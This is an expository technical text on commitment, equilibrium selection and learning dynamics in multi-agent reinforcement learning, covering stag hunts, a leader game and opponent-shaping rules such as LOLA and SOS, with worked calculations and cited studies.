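So far the follower has seen the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose the leader chooses U or D and the follower sees a signal of that action, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays U, it will attribute a D signal to error and still play R. But then the leader can switch to D and get 4. So the leader cannot play U in any pure-strategy equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader plays D and the follower plays L whatever the signal.

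The same reasoning brings the coordination problem back into the stag hunt. Both players hunting stag is still an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, because a follower who is certain the leader chose hare will dismiss a stag signal as a mistake.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They prove that the kind of game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of the leader game, if signals are wrong with probability ε, the leader plays U with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The follower always plays R after a U signal and plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a D signal.

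With 10% noise, the leader plays U 82% of the time. Because it sometimes plays D, a D signal is now informative. Two thirds of D signals are true, which leaves the follower indifferent, so it is willing to play R after 37.5% of them. This punishes the leader just enough to make it indifferent between U and D. The leader averages 2.88 with 10% noise and 2.99 with 1% noise, compared with 3 under perfect observation.

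The pure equilibrium still exists, as does another mixed one close to it, so van Damme and Hurkens need a reason to expect the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. They combine two theories of equilibrium selection, which together select it. With more players the guarantee is weaker. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one of the outcomes with perfect observation survives small noise, though others may not, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

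Huck and Müller (1998) tested this question with students in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The leader's payoffs, in German marks, were 1.6 times those in the running game, but the follower's payoffs differed. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and sealed it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the label on the outside showed that choice correctly. Each player met a new partner every round.

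| Wrong labels | Rounds | Leaders | Chose the Stackelberg action, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's prediction partly holds in the first round, when 10% noise put most leaders off the Stackelberg action, but it fails once players have experience. Followers ignore the label in the pure equilibrium, yet in the experiment they disregarded it in only 16 of the 212 cases where it showed the Stackelberg action. Huck and Müller's explanation is that followers treated the label as if it were the action, and leaders learned that they did. They suspect that the leaders without noise drifted away from the Stackelberg action out of boredom. A learning follower trained on the same signals might well behave the same way, since responding to the signal raises the follower's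 payoff whenever leaders sometimes play each action. This is a guess based on a small experiment with people.

Observation can also be accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, including the quantity-setting market that Stackelberg studied, a small cost of observing the leader's action leads to the same payoffs as if the action were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, and a leader who knows that nobody is looking has no reason to keep to the commitment. Commitment becomes valuable again if players occasionally make mistakes.

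Mixing again preserves the value of commitment in the leader game. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by a small amount *k*, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays D with probability *k*, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R without looking. The leader then averages exactly 3. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) similarly finds that a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

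### Followers who infer the commitment from past play

Learning agents rarely publish their policies, so a follower usually has to infer the leader's probabilities from its past actions. This can help the leader. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves that a player can secure at least the Stackelberg payoff, averaged over games, by teaching an opponent whose learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game. But a follower with a limited record will misjudge the probabilities, and when the leader uses the best mixed commitment, even a small error can change the follower's response.

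*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) models a follower that sees *N* past actions, takes their frequencies as the leader's mixed strategy and best-responds to it. Suppose the leader in the running game commits to playing D two thirds of the time. In roughly half of all samples, D will turn up more often than that, and the follower will respond with L. A longer record makes the errors smaller, but even the smallest error in the wrong direction changes the response. The leader therefore does better by playing D less than two thirds of the time, and it can move closer to that boundary as the record grows. The figures below come from applying this model of the follower to the running game.

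| Past actions seen | Leader's payoff with D at 2/3 | Best probability of D | Leader's payoff there | Follower's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 36% | 3.30 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 55% | 3.53 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 62% | 3.62 | 0.76 |

With D at 2/3, the leader earns less than the 3 it would get from committing to U, and even a thousand observations hardly raise its payoff. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this loss persists however long the record is, if the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff jumps when the follower switches. They also construct a safer commitment by moving slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired response. Its shortfall from the ideal payoff shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of observations. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the safer commitment did much better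 on average than the textbook one, even when the attacker had a long record.

A leader can occasionally gain when the follower misjudges its strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a follower's mistake can only help the leader, and in one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples the leader's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the follower has seen only one of its actions. But they show that, in general, the most a leader could gain this way shrinks as the follower sees more of its actions.

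Pure commitments avoid the problem because the leader always plays the same action. A follower who has seen the leader play U once has the right estimate and responds with R. In the running game, a short record also protects the follower. The leader's best commitment gives both players more than they earn in the equilibrium when the follower has only ten observations, but not when the follower has a hundred.

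## Predicting where ordinary gradient learners end up

Most learning agents cannot commit to a strategy. The payoffs and starting policies are enough to predict where gradient learners end up in the two games.

### The dividing line in the stag hunt

Let *x* and *y* be the row and column players' probabilities of hunting stag. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability *y*, stag pays 14*y* − 10 on average and hare pays 2*y* + 1. The row player's slope is the difference,

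12*y* − 11,

and the column player's slope is 12*x* − 11. Each slope changes sign when the partner's probability passes 11/12, the game's risk threshold.

If both players hunt stag with probability 11/12, both slopes are zero and neither player moves. This is the mixed equilibrium, and it is unstable. To see why, let *u* = *x* − 11/12 and *v* = *y* − 11/12. Then *u* changes at the rate 12*v*, and *v* changes at the rate 12*u*. The sum *u* + *v* therefore moves away from zero at 12 times its own size, while the difference *u* − *v* shrinks towards zero. The hunters become more alike as they learn, and their average moves further from 11/12. If the average starts above 11/12 they end at joint stag, and if it starts below they end at joint hare. The boundary is the line

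*x* + *y* = 11/6.

A hunter can therefore start below the threshold and still end up hunting stag, if its partner starts far enough above the threshold. Suppose the row player starts with a 0.97 probability of hunting stag and the column player with 0.88. With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes them to 0.926 and 0.944, both above 11/12, and from there both rise until they always hunt stag. If the column player starts at 0.85 instead, the first step takes them to 0.89 and 0.914, both below 11/12, and they end up both hunting hare.

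On the square of starting policies, the line cuts a small triangle off the corner where both players hunt stag. The triangle's two short sides are each 1/6 long, so its area is 1/72. If the starting policies are spread evenly over the square and the steps are small, 1.4% of training runs reach joint stag. For a risk threshold *k*, the same calculation gives a share of 2(1 − *k*)² when *k* is at least one half and 1 − 2*k*² when it is below one half.

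A builder who restarts the running game from new random policies would need 72 attempts on average to reach joint stag once, and 215 for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. These figures assume the starts cover the whole square. Many neural networks begin close to even odds, because small initial weights give every action a similar score. If every start lies between, say, 0.3 and 0.7, restarting will never reach joint stag in this game. When both players start very near one half, the outcome depends only on whether the threshold is above or below one half, so plain gradient learning converges to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

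### A looser bound, and training runs with a real algorithm

Tang and colleagues also calculated how often gradient learning finds joint stag from evenly spread starts, but they proved an upper bound instead of working out the exact share. Their Theorem 1 uses the ratio of the two differences behind the risk threshold, ε = (*a* − *b*)/(*d* − *c*), which is 1/11 in the running game. The probability of reaching joint stag is at most

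(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²),

or 16%. This is more than eleven times the exact figure because the proof counts every start at which at least one hunter is above the threshold. One confident hunter is usually not enough. If the row player starts at 0.95 and the column player at 0.5, the column player's slope is +0.4 but the row player's is −5, so the row player gives up on stag long before the column player takes it up. Of the starts that the bound includes, only 2 in 23 lead to joint stag.

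The difference affects how many restarts to plan for. Tang and colleagues infer from their bound that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. When ε is small, the exact share shrinks with the square of ε, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of restarts needed.

| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Risk threshold | Exact share of starts that reach stag | Upper bound from Theorem 1 |
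|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 0.07% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

Tang and colleagues then trained agents ten times on each row of this table except −10. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that follows estimated gradients but limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents rarely reached joint stag, and did so less often as the payoff for hunting stag alone fell.

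This agrees with the calculation in direction, but ten runs are too few to check the percentages. At a true success rate of 4.1%, about two-thirds of ten-run batches would contain no successes. The agents also played ten rounds per episode and saw both agents' actions from the previous round. They could therefore have learned to respond to each other, which a single probability can't represent, but this evidently didn't lead them to succeed.

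### The leader game has only one basin

In the leader game, the row player's slope towards D is +1 everywhere, so the basin of (D, L) is the whole square. With a step size of 0.1, the learners get there within about 19 steps from any starting point.

Payoffs during training could mislead an evaluator. Suppose again that the row player starts by choosing U and the column player by choosing R, each with probability 0.9. The row player's average payoff begins at 2.9 and rises to 3.8 after eight steps, above the 3.67 it could get from its best mixed commitment. By then it plays D 90% of the time, and the column player, whose payoff has dropped from 1.63 to about 0.2, has barely begun to react. Ten steps later the column player always plays L and the row player gets 2. Somebody who stopped training after eight steps, or looked only at the row player's best score, would report that the agents had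 beaten the Stackelberg outcome.

Neither restarts nor better exploration can help in the leader game. In the stag hunt, an agent may not have discovered that joint stag is worth having, whereas in the leader game more experience only makes the row player more certain that D yields 1 more than U. Random actions would change the column player's response only if they made the row player play U more than a third of the time, which requires choosing at random in more than two thirds of rounds. That much randomness acts as a commitment, and the effect is lost when the builder reduces it.

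### The learning rule moves the line

The triangle of 1/72 applies to agents that adjust their probabilities directly. If the agents instead adjust log-odds or some other score, their relative speeds change, which shifts the boundary between the basins.

The best-studied alternative is *replicator dynamics*, which biologists developed to describe how the shares of competing types change in a population. An action's probability grows in proportion to its current value and to how much better the action does than the average. With two actions, this multiplies the ordinary slope by *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the probability of one of them, so a player that almost always chooses the same action changes its strategy slowly.

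*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) compares gradient learning with replicator dynamics on symmetric two-by-two games with two competing equilibria. It proves that gradient learning gives the better average result exactly when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. When the other equilibrium is risk-dominant, as in the running game, replicator dynamics does better.

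The proof depends on finding a quantity that stays constant as the players learn, because that quantity must have the same value at every starting point on the boundary as at the mixed equilibrium. For replicator dynamics in the running game, the boundary is the curve where *x*¹¹(1 − *x*) equals *y*¹¹(1 − *y*), excluding the diagonal *x* = *y*. Starting points on the stag side of the curve make up 2.1% of the square, compared with 1.4% under gradient learning.

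Suppose two hunters start with probabilities 0.99 and 0.80 of hunting stag. Their average is below 11/12, so gradient learners end at joint hare. The first hunter's slope is −1.4 and the second's is only +0.88, so the first's probability falls faster than the second's rises. Replicator dynamics multiplies the first slope by about 0.01 and the second by 0.16. The first hunter's probability then hardly changes while the second's rises, and they end at joint stag.

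The same slowness favors hare when stag is the less risky choice. If the threshold were 1/12 instead of 11/12, gradient learners would reach joint stag from 98.6% of starts and replicator learners from 97.9%. Sakos and colleagues also simulated larger games, with up to 20 actions per player, using 100 random games at each size. In all of them, the best equilibrium was also the least risky. Gradient learning did slightly better throughout. With ten actions, the best possible total payoff was on average 1.13 times what gradient learners achieved and 1.22 times what replicator learners did.

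For the running game, the choice between these two rules hardly matters, since either one fails to reach joint stag about 98 times in 100. Rules that account for the partner's next update can enlarge the stag basin much more.

Which calculation applies depends on how the program updates its policy. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026) worked this out for one common design, the *actor-critic* agent, in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*. One component of such an agent estimates how good each situation is, and another uses those estimates to adjust the policy. The policies follow replicator dynamics if each policy stores a score for each action, the agents collect a lot of experience between updates, and the policies change much more slowly than the estimates.

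Developers often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. In Geng and colleagues' equations, the bonus acts like mutation in a biological population, pushing all actions back towards equal probability. They found that a moderate bonus enlarges the set of starting points that lead to cooperation in a two-state prisoner's dilemma.

An entropy bonus is riskier in the running stag hunt, because equal probabilities lie deep inside the hare basin. Substituting the game's payoffs into the equilibrium condition shows that joint stag survives only if the bonus has a weight below about 0.2. Above that, the bonus keeps each hunter random enough that the other prefers hare, and the stag outcome disappears. A builder who raises the bonus after disappointing results could therefore eliminate the outcome it was meant to help the learners reach.

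### Noise that never stops

The calculations so far assume that agents follow their slopes exactly. Real agents estimate slopes from samples and keep trying other actions, and if this noise never stops, it will eventually carry a pair out of either basin. The starting point then stops mattering, so we instead predict where the agents spend most of their time. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, did this for agents who usually best-respond but occasionally make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, these agents spend nearly all their time at the outcome that is hardest to leave by mistake, which in a two-by-two stag hunt is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

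*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple rule of this type called *log-linear learning*. In each round, one randomly chosen player reconsiders its action while the other repeats its last one. The likelihood that the reconsidering player chooses an action rises exponentially with that action's payoff against the partner's last action.

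Suppose each extra point of payoff in the running game makes an action ten times as likely. At joint stag, a player who switches to hare loses 1 point, so a player who reconsiders makes this mistake one time in 11. At joint hare, a player who switches to stag loses 11 points, so a player who reconsiders makes that mistake about one time in 100 billion. A pair that starts at joint stag reaches joint hare after 23 rounds on average. In the long run, the pair spends ten billion times as long at joint hare as at joint stag.

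With less noise, the ratio becomes even more extreme, but the waits also get longer. A training run of ordinary length may end long before the first escape, so the basin it started in still determines the result. The long-run theory is more relevant to agents that keep learning after deployment. Even if somebody has carefully brought a pair to joint stag, one small mistake can make them lose it.

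A designer can change the outcome by changing how agents respond to mistakes. Jason Marden and colleagues devised a rule in which each agent is either "content" or "discontent". A content agent repeats its action and very rarely tries another, while a discontent agent chooses at random. When something changes, an agent with a higher reward is more likely to become content. Outcomes with low rewards are therefore less stable, and in the long run the agents settle on the outcome with the highest total reward. This guarantee requires that every group of agents smaller than the whole can always affect the reward of at least one agent outside it.

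Zhang and colleagues compared Marden's rule with log-linear learning in a two-stage stag hunt. The players get 3.75 each if both hunt stag in both stages. Catching a hare takes only one stage, and they get 1 each if both do so. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learners concentrated on joint hare, while agents using Marden's rule concentrated on joint stag. The payoffs and the rest of the program were the same for both rules.

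Marden's rule can select an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. In the leader game, the total payoff is highest at (U, R), where it is 5. The rule should settle there if both players' payoffs are scaled by the same factor. If the row player tries D, the column player gets nothing, almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random, which ends the row player's gain.

This works only because neither agent follows its own gradient. If an ordinary gradient learner replaced the row player, it would go back to D. Zhang and colleagues also use a rule that selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward, and in the leader game that can only be (D, L).

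These guarantees apply in the limit where training continues forever and noise shrinks to zero. Zhang and colleagues don't show how long it takes to get near that limit. Their method also needs each agent to observe the others' actions and store a value for every combination of actions, which takes much more memory as the number of agents grows.

### Stag hunts in which plain learners succeed

Published results on the stag hunt can look contradictory because the games studied have different thresholds. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) used payoffs of 5 for joint stag, 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for joint hare. Deep policy gradient, a gradient learner with a neural network, reached joint stag in all 30 runs. So did a plain evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the policy and moves towards those that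 score well.

The threshold in that game is one half, so the stag basin covers half of the square, 36 times its share in the running game. Two other methods came close to the predicted 50% rate of joint stag. An optimistic gradient method, which corrects each step using the previous slope, reached it in 60% of runs, and fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the partner's average past behaviour, reached it in 47%.

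The threshold doesn't explain the two perfect records. Shi and colleagues suspected that these payoffs happened to suit deep policy gradient, which reached the outcome they wanted in only half of its runs on another coordination game. When the threshold is one half, agents that start near even odds are almost at the threshold, and a slight bias in the algorithm can lead every run to the same outcome.

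That bias can also favour hare. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and 1, again with a threshold of one half. They trained pairs of Q-learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and mostly choose the higher one, for 50,000 steps while the share of random actions fell from 30% to 1%. Pairs with no memory of earlier rounds settled on joint hare, while pairs that remembered the last two rounds ended up choosing each action about half the time. Most pairs that included an agent modelled on loss-averse people reached joint stag in the same game, even though loss aversion might seem to make hunting stag less attractive.

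Success at a threshold of 50% is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can handle risky cooperation. A test at 90% would be much more informative, because an unaided gradient learner should reach joint stag there only 2% of the time.

### Stag hunts on a grid

In more realistic environments, hunting stag is a skill that agents must learn over many moves, and the risk threshold is a rougher guide to where they end up. Tang and colleagues built a game called Monster-Hunt on a five-by-five grid, in which two agents gain 5 each for catching a monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. If the game were a single encounter, the risk threshold would be 4/7, or 57%, and starting strategies drawn uniformly at random would lead to the monster 37% of the time. In the full game, standard gradient learning always settled on a strategy with lower payoffs than the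 best one available, as did training many pairs in parallel and adding rewards for visiting unfamiliar situations. Tang and colleagues found the better strategy by training agents on randomly altered rewards.

In the second grid game, Escalation, cooperation becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Two agents gain 1 each whenever they step onto a lit cell together, after which a neighbouring cell lights up. If only one agent steps onto the lit cell after *L* joint steps, it loses 0.9*L*. Considering only the next step, an agent should expect to gain from continuing if the chance that its partner also continues is above 47% after one joint step, 82% after five and 90% after ten. Agents can settle on cooperating for any number of steps and then leaving together, so a single training run is weak evidence of how far cooperation could have gone.

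Tang and colleagues also saw cooperation break down in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. The two agents first learned to hunt and sometimes worked together to surround their prey. Then one agent happened to eat part of the other and received a large immediate bonus. After that, the agents became more aggressive and ended up hunting alone and keeping their distance. This resembles a pair of stag hunters who start just below the line and slide down, except that these agents discovered the temptation by accident.

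*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, by Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), reports the clearest conflict with the payoff calculation. Two agents on a five-by-five grid could catch a stag together for 25 each or collect a plant for 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. The threshold for these rewards is 3/26, or 11.5%. Hunting is the risk-dominant choice by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, since it pays 12 on average against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, although the paper applies the term to foraging. If each agent simply chose between the two, gradient learners should reach joint hunting from 97% of starts.

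Yasir and colleagues made eight versions of the game by fixing or randomising the agents' starting cells, the stag's starting cell and the stag's movement. When the movement wasn't random, the stag walked towards the nearest agent. The researchers trained a separate PPO learner for each agent, five times in each version. In five versions the agents almost always hunted together. In the other three they almost always foraged, and neither a search for better training settings nor twelve times as much training changed that.

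Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the safe option, but the failures follow a slightly more specific pattern. The stag moved at random in all three, and in one of them nothing else was random. However, agents succeeded in a version where both the stag's movement and its starting cell were random. A stag that wanders is harder to catch together than one that comes to the agents.

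The agents may therefore have failed because they were bad at hunting, rather than because they doubted each other. Suppose both always go after the stag but arrive together only a fraction *f* of the time, and each loses 1 otherwise. Hunting then pays 26*f* − 1 on average, which is more than a plant pays only if *f* is above 11.5%. Agents that have just begun to learn probably arrive together less often than this, so their gradients point towards plants before they can get better at hunting.

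A further experiment supports this explanation. Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller that moved both agents and received their combined reward. This controller had no partner to distrust, but it still settled on low rewards in the same three versions.

A payoff table measured with fully trained hunters can therefore be far too optimistic. In the three versions that failed, Yasir and colleagues later measured the average payoffs of trained hunters and foragers against each other, which put the threshold between 10% and 19%. These averages describe the choice facing agents that already know how to hunt. To predict where training will go, a builder also needs the payoffs of unskilled hunters, which they can estimate by pairing policies saved early in training.

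Yasir and colleagues trained those hunters by removing the reward for plants and giving the agents a small penalty for every step. After 500 rounds of training, they restored the original rewards and trained the agents for another 500. The agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more than foragers do, as one would expect if joint hunting is stable once learned.

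## Using learning rules that anticipate the other agent

An ordinary gradient learner computes its gradient as if its partner's policy will stay fixed, but the partner then updates too. *Opponent shaping* drops that assumption. Before each update, the agent predicts its partner's next update and how its own policy would change it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed the best-known rule of this kind, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They call every other agent an "opponent", even one with the same interests.

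An agent that anticipates the other can change the outcome of both running examples, but only if it looks far enough ahead. In the stag hunt, looking too far ahead can leave one agent hunting alone permanently.

### Three terms in one slope

Suppose each agent has one adjustable number, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for the second, and their payoffs are V₁ and V₂. The first agent expects its partner to take one ordinary gradient step of size α, the *look-ahead rate*, and wants the highest payoff after that step. Its slope is then

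∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂)(∂V₂/∂θ₂) + α (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂).

- The ordinary gradient, ∂V₁/∂θ₁, treats the partner as fixed.
- The *LookAhead correction* adjusts that gradient for where the partner will be after its step. The agent still takes the step itself as given.
- The *shaping term* accounts for the agent's influence on the step. It multiplies the change in the partner's step by the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's own payoff.

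The LookAhead rule, which Zhang and Lesser published in 2010, uses only the ordinary gradient and the LookAhead correction. LOLA adds the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues' original LOLA formula left out the LookAhead correction, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) put it back. Below, "LOLA" means the version with all three terms unless otherwise stated.

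Garrido-Merchán shows the effect in a small game. One agent controls a number *x* and receives *xy*, while the other controls *y* and receives −*xy*. Both start at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. Ordinary learners circle the equilibrium at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps. If the first agent anticipates the second's step, its slope changes from *y* to *y* − 0.2*x*. Each correction contributes half of the change. The distance then shrinks to 0.502 instead.

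### The leader game needs a large look-ahead rate

Let *p* again be the row player's probability of D and *q* the column player's probability of L. The row player's ordinary slope towards D is 1. Its LookAhead correction is zero, because D pays 1 more than U whatever the column player does. The shaping term is where the leader's advantage comes in. The column player's slope towards L is 3*p* − 2, so raising *p* by 0.1 makes its next step 0.3α larger, and the row player loses 2 for every unit by which *q* rises. The shaping term is therefore −2 × 3α, and the row player's full slope is

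1 − 6α.

The row player moves towards U only if α is above 1/6. Below that, anticipation slows the movement towards D but doesn't reverse it, and the players still end at (D, L).

A column player that uses the same rule has a slope of 3*p* − 2 + 3α, because it expects the row player to take an ordinary step towards D. When α is 0.2, the pair reaches (U, R) from every starting point, whereas ordinary learners always reach (D, L). The pair takes 25 steps to get there from even odds with a step size of 0.1.

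α can also be too large. If it is above 2/3, the column player expects such a large move towards D that it plays L even when the row player always plays U. They end at (U, L), where the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 0, so both do worse than at the ordinary equilibrium. This can't happen if only the row player anticipates, because an ordinary column player responds to the row player's actual play.

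These slopes ignore the fact that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the row player's program accounts for those limits and the column player is an ordinary learner. Once the column player always plays R, the row player can shift some probability back to D without changing the column player's next response. With α above 1/6, the row player settles at *p* = 2/3, the best mixed commitment, instead of always playing U. How a program handles the limits can therefore determine which Stackelberg outcome the agents reach.

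If the policies are log-odds instead, the row player's slope has the same sign as

1 − 6α*q*²(1 − *q*)².

The product *q*²(1 − *q*)² peaks at 1/16, when *q* is one half, so the row player never turns towards U unless α is above 8/3. At *q* = 0.1, the row player needs an α above 20. As the column player becomes more certain of R, its log-odds respond less and less to the row player, whose reason for playing U disappears, so no fixed α can hold log-odds learners at (U, R).

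Qiao and colleagues report an α of 0.1, which is too small under either representation. With an α this small, we would expect LOLA and the other rules they compared to finish near (D, L), as they did.

### The stag hunt gains a basin and a new way to fail

With *x* and *y* as the two hunters' probabilities of hunting stag, the row player's three terms are

- 12*y* − 11 for the ordinary gradient,
- α(144*x* − 132) for the LookAhead correction, and
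- α(144*x* + 24) for the shaping term.

They add up to

12*y* − 11 + α(288*x* − 108).

When both hunters start with even odds of hunting stag, the ordinary gradient is −5. The LookAhead correction is −60α, so looking ahead without shaping pushes the hunter further towards hare, because it expects its partner to hunt stag less often. The shaping term is +96α, because hunting stag more often makes the partner's shift towards hare smaller. The total is −5 + 36α, which favours stag if α is above 5/36, or about 0.139.

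A smaller α still helps hunters who start with more confidence in each other, but when α is above about 0.061 the game has a new stable end point, where the row player always hunts stag and the column player always takes the hare. The row player's slope there is −11 + 180α, which is positive when α is above 11/180, because the row player expects the column player to switch to stag, as an ordinary learner would. The column player's slope is 1 − 108α, which is already negative at that α, because the column player expects the row player to switch to hare. Each agent wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner, so neither changes its action, and they keep receiving −10 and 3.

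The shares below show how much the look-ahead rate matters in the running game when both hunters use LOLA. They come from following the slopes in small steps from evenly spread starting policies.

| Look-ahead rate α | Both hunt stag | Both take hares | One hunts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary gradient) | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 29% | 34% |

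Most of the increase in joint stag comes at small α, before lone hunting appears. Raising α from 0.06 to 0.2 adds 7 percentage points to joint stag and 34 to lone hunting. At α = 0.2, two hunters who each start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag reach joint stag, but a pair that starts at 0.7 and 0.3 ends with one hunting stag alone. Ordinary learners with the same unequal start would have reached joint hare, where each gets 1.

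The LookAhead correction causes the new end point. Under Foerster and colleagues' original rule, which omits it, the column player's slope in the mismatched cell is 1 + 24α, so that player joins the hunt. At α = 0.1, the same calculation gives joint stag from 79% of starts with the original rule and 34% with all three terms. Two implementations of "LOLA" can therefore give very different results in the same stag hunt.

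Lone hunting also disappears if only one hunter anticipates the other's learning. At α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, an anticipating hunter and an ordinary learner who both start at even odds reach joint stag in twelve steps. The ordinary learner switches to always taking the hare after the first step, but it slowly moves to stag once its partner is certain to hunt stag. The anticipating hunter's average payoff falls as low as −10 before they reach joint stag. That loss is harmless in a simulation but may be unacceptable for an agent learning in deployment.

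Log-odds policies multiply the part of the slope that contains α by *y*²(1 − *y*)², so hunters at even odds need an α above 20/9 (about 2.2) to move towards stag. Lone hunting is no longer a permanent end point, because the shaping term vanishes as the partner becomes certain to take the hare. But a hunter that is nearly certain to hunt stag still changes its probabilities very slowly, so training can end before it stops hunting alone.

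### How LOLA loses equilibria, and what SOS changes

At an equilibrium where neither player's payoff changes with a small adjustment to its own policy, the ordinary gradient and the LookAhead correction are both zero, but the shaping term usually isn't. A LOLA agent that starts there therefore usually moves away, even if that makes every agent worse off.

Letcher and colleagues built the *tandem game* to show this. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and push with forces *x* and *y*. Each rider's loss is (*x* + *y*)² minus twice its own force, so both would like to push forwards, but they lose when their forces don't cancel. Every point with *x* + *y* = 1 is an equilibrium, and the average loss there is zero. Each LOLA rider expects the other to ease off if it pushes harder, so both push too hard. With α at 0.1, they settle where *x* + *y* = 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9, as Letcher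 and colleagues also found in 300 training runs. They call this behaviour arrogant.

They proposed *Stable Opponent Shaping* (SOS) to correct it. SOS multiplies LOLA's shaping term by a weight between 0 and 1 and recalculates the weight at every step. Two tests limit the weight, and SOS uses the smaller result:

1. The combined update for both agents must point broadly the same way as LookAhead's. If the shaping term pulls against LookAhead too strongly, SOS reduces it until the update passes.
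2. When the agents' ordinary gradients together become shorter than a chosen cut-off, the weight drops to the square of their length. Close to an equilibrium, SOS therefore becomes almost identical to LookAhead, which stays there.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, SOS converges to a stable equilibrium of this kind if it starts close enough to one, and that it can converge only to points where the ordinary gradients are zero. In the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss to zero.

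SOS also kept LOLA's main advantage in the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, in which two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and can respond to each other's last move. Agents using either rule mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous action, while LookAhead agents mostly defected.

The guarantee is a disadvantage for a builder who wants (U, R) in the leader game. A rule designed to preserve ordinary equilibria also preserves (D, L), because neither test measures whether an equilibrium is a good one. LOLA with a large α leaves (D, L) because it lacks this guarantee.

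Agents with different owners may not settle on SOS. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) paired SOS and LOLA learners in the tandem game. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Each owner was better off choosing LOLA whatever the other chose, so the choice of learning rule was itself a prisoner's dilemma.

### The rules as approximations to a leader's strategy

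A leader's problem contains two maximisations, because choosing the best policy to commit to requires finding the follower's best response to each possible policy. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Danger Of Arrogance* that many learning rules that anticipate the other agent come from replacing both maximisations with steps that take less computation.

| Estimate of the follower's best response | How the leader updates its own policy | Resulting rule |
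|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, taken as given | One gradient step | LookAhead |
| One gradient step that depends on the leader's policy | One gradient step | Exact LOLA |
| The same, with the leader's payoff approximated by a straight line | One gradient step | LOLA |
| A blend of LookAhead's estimate and LOLA's | One gradient step | SOS |
| Many gradient steps | One gradient step | Good Shepherd |
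| The best of several random samples | One gradient step | SaGa |
| The best of several random samples | A move towards the best of several random samples | SaSa |

In the two games used as running examples, each player's payoff is linear in the partner's probability when policies are probabilities, so exact LOLA and LOLA are the same rule.

The derivation shows why a small α fails in the leader game. Committing to U is worthwhile because the column player eventually switches completely from L to R, but LOLA includes only the first small step of that switch. If the row player simulates *n* steps of size α, its slope becomes 1 − 6*n*α. With α at 0.01, the slope after one step is still 0.94 towards D, and it takes seventeen steps to turn it towards U.

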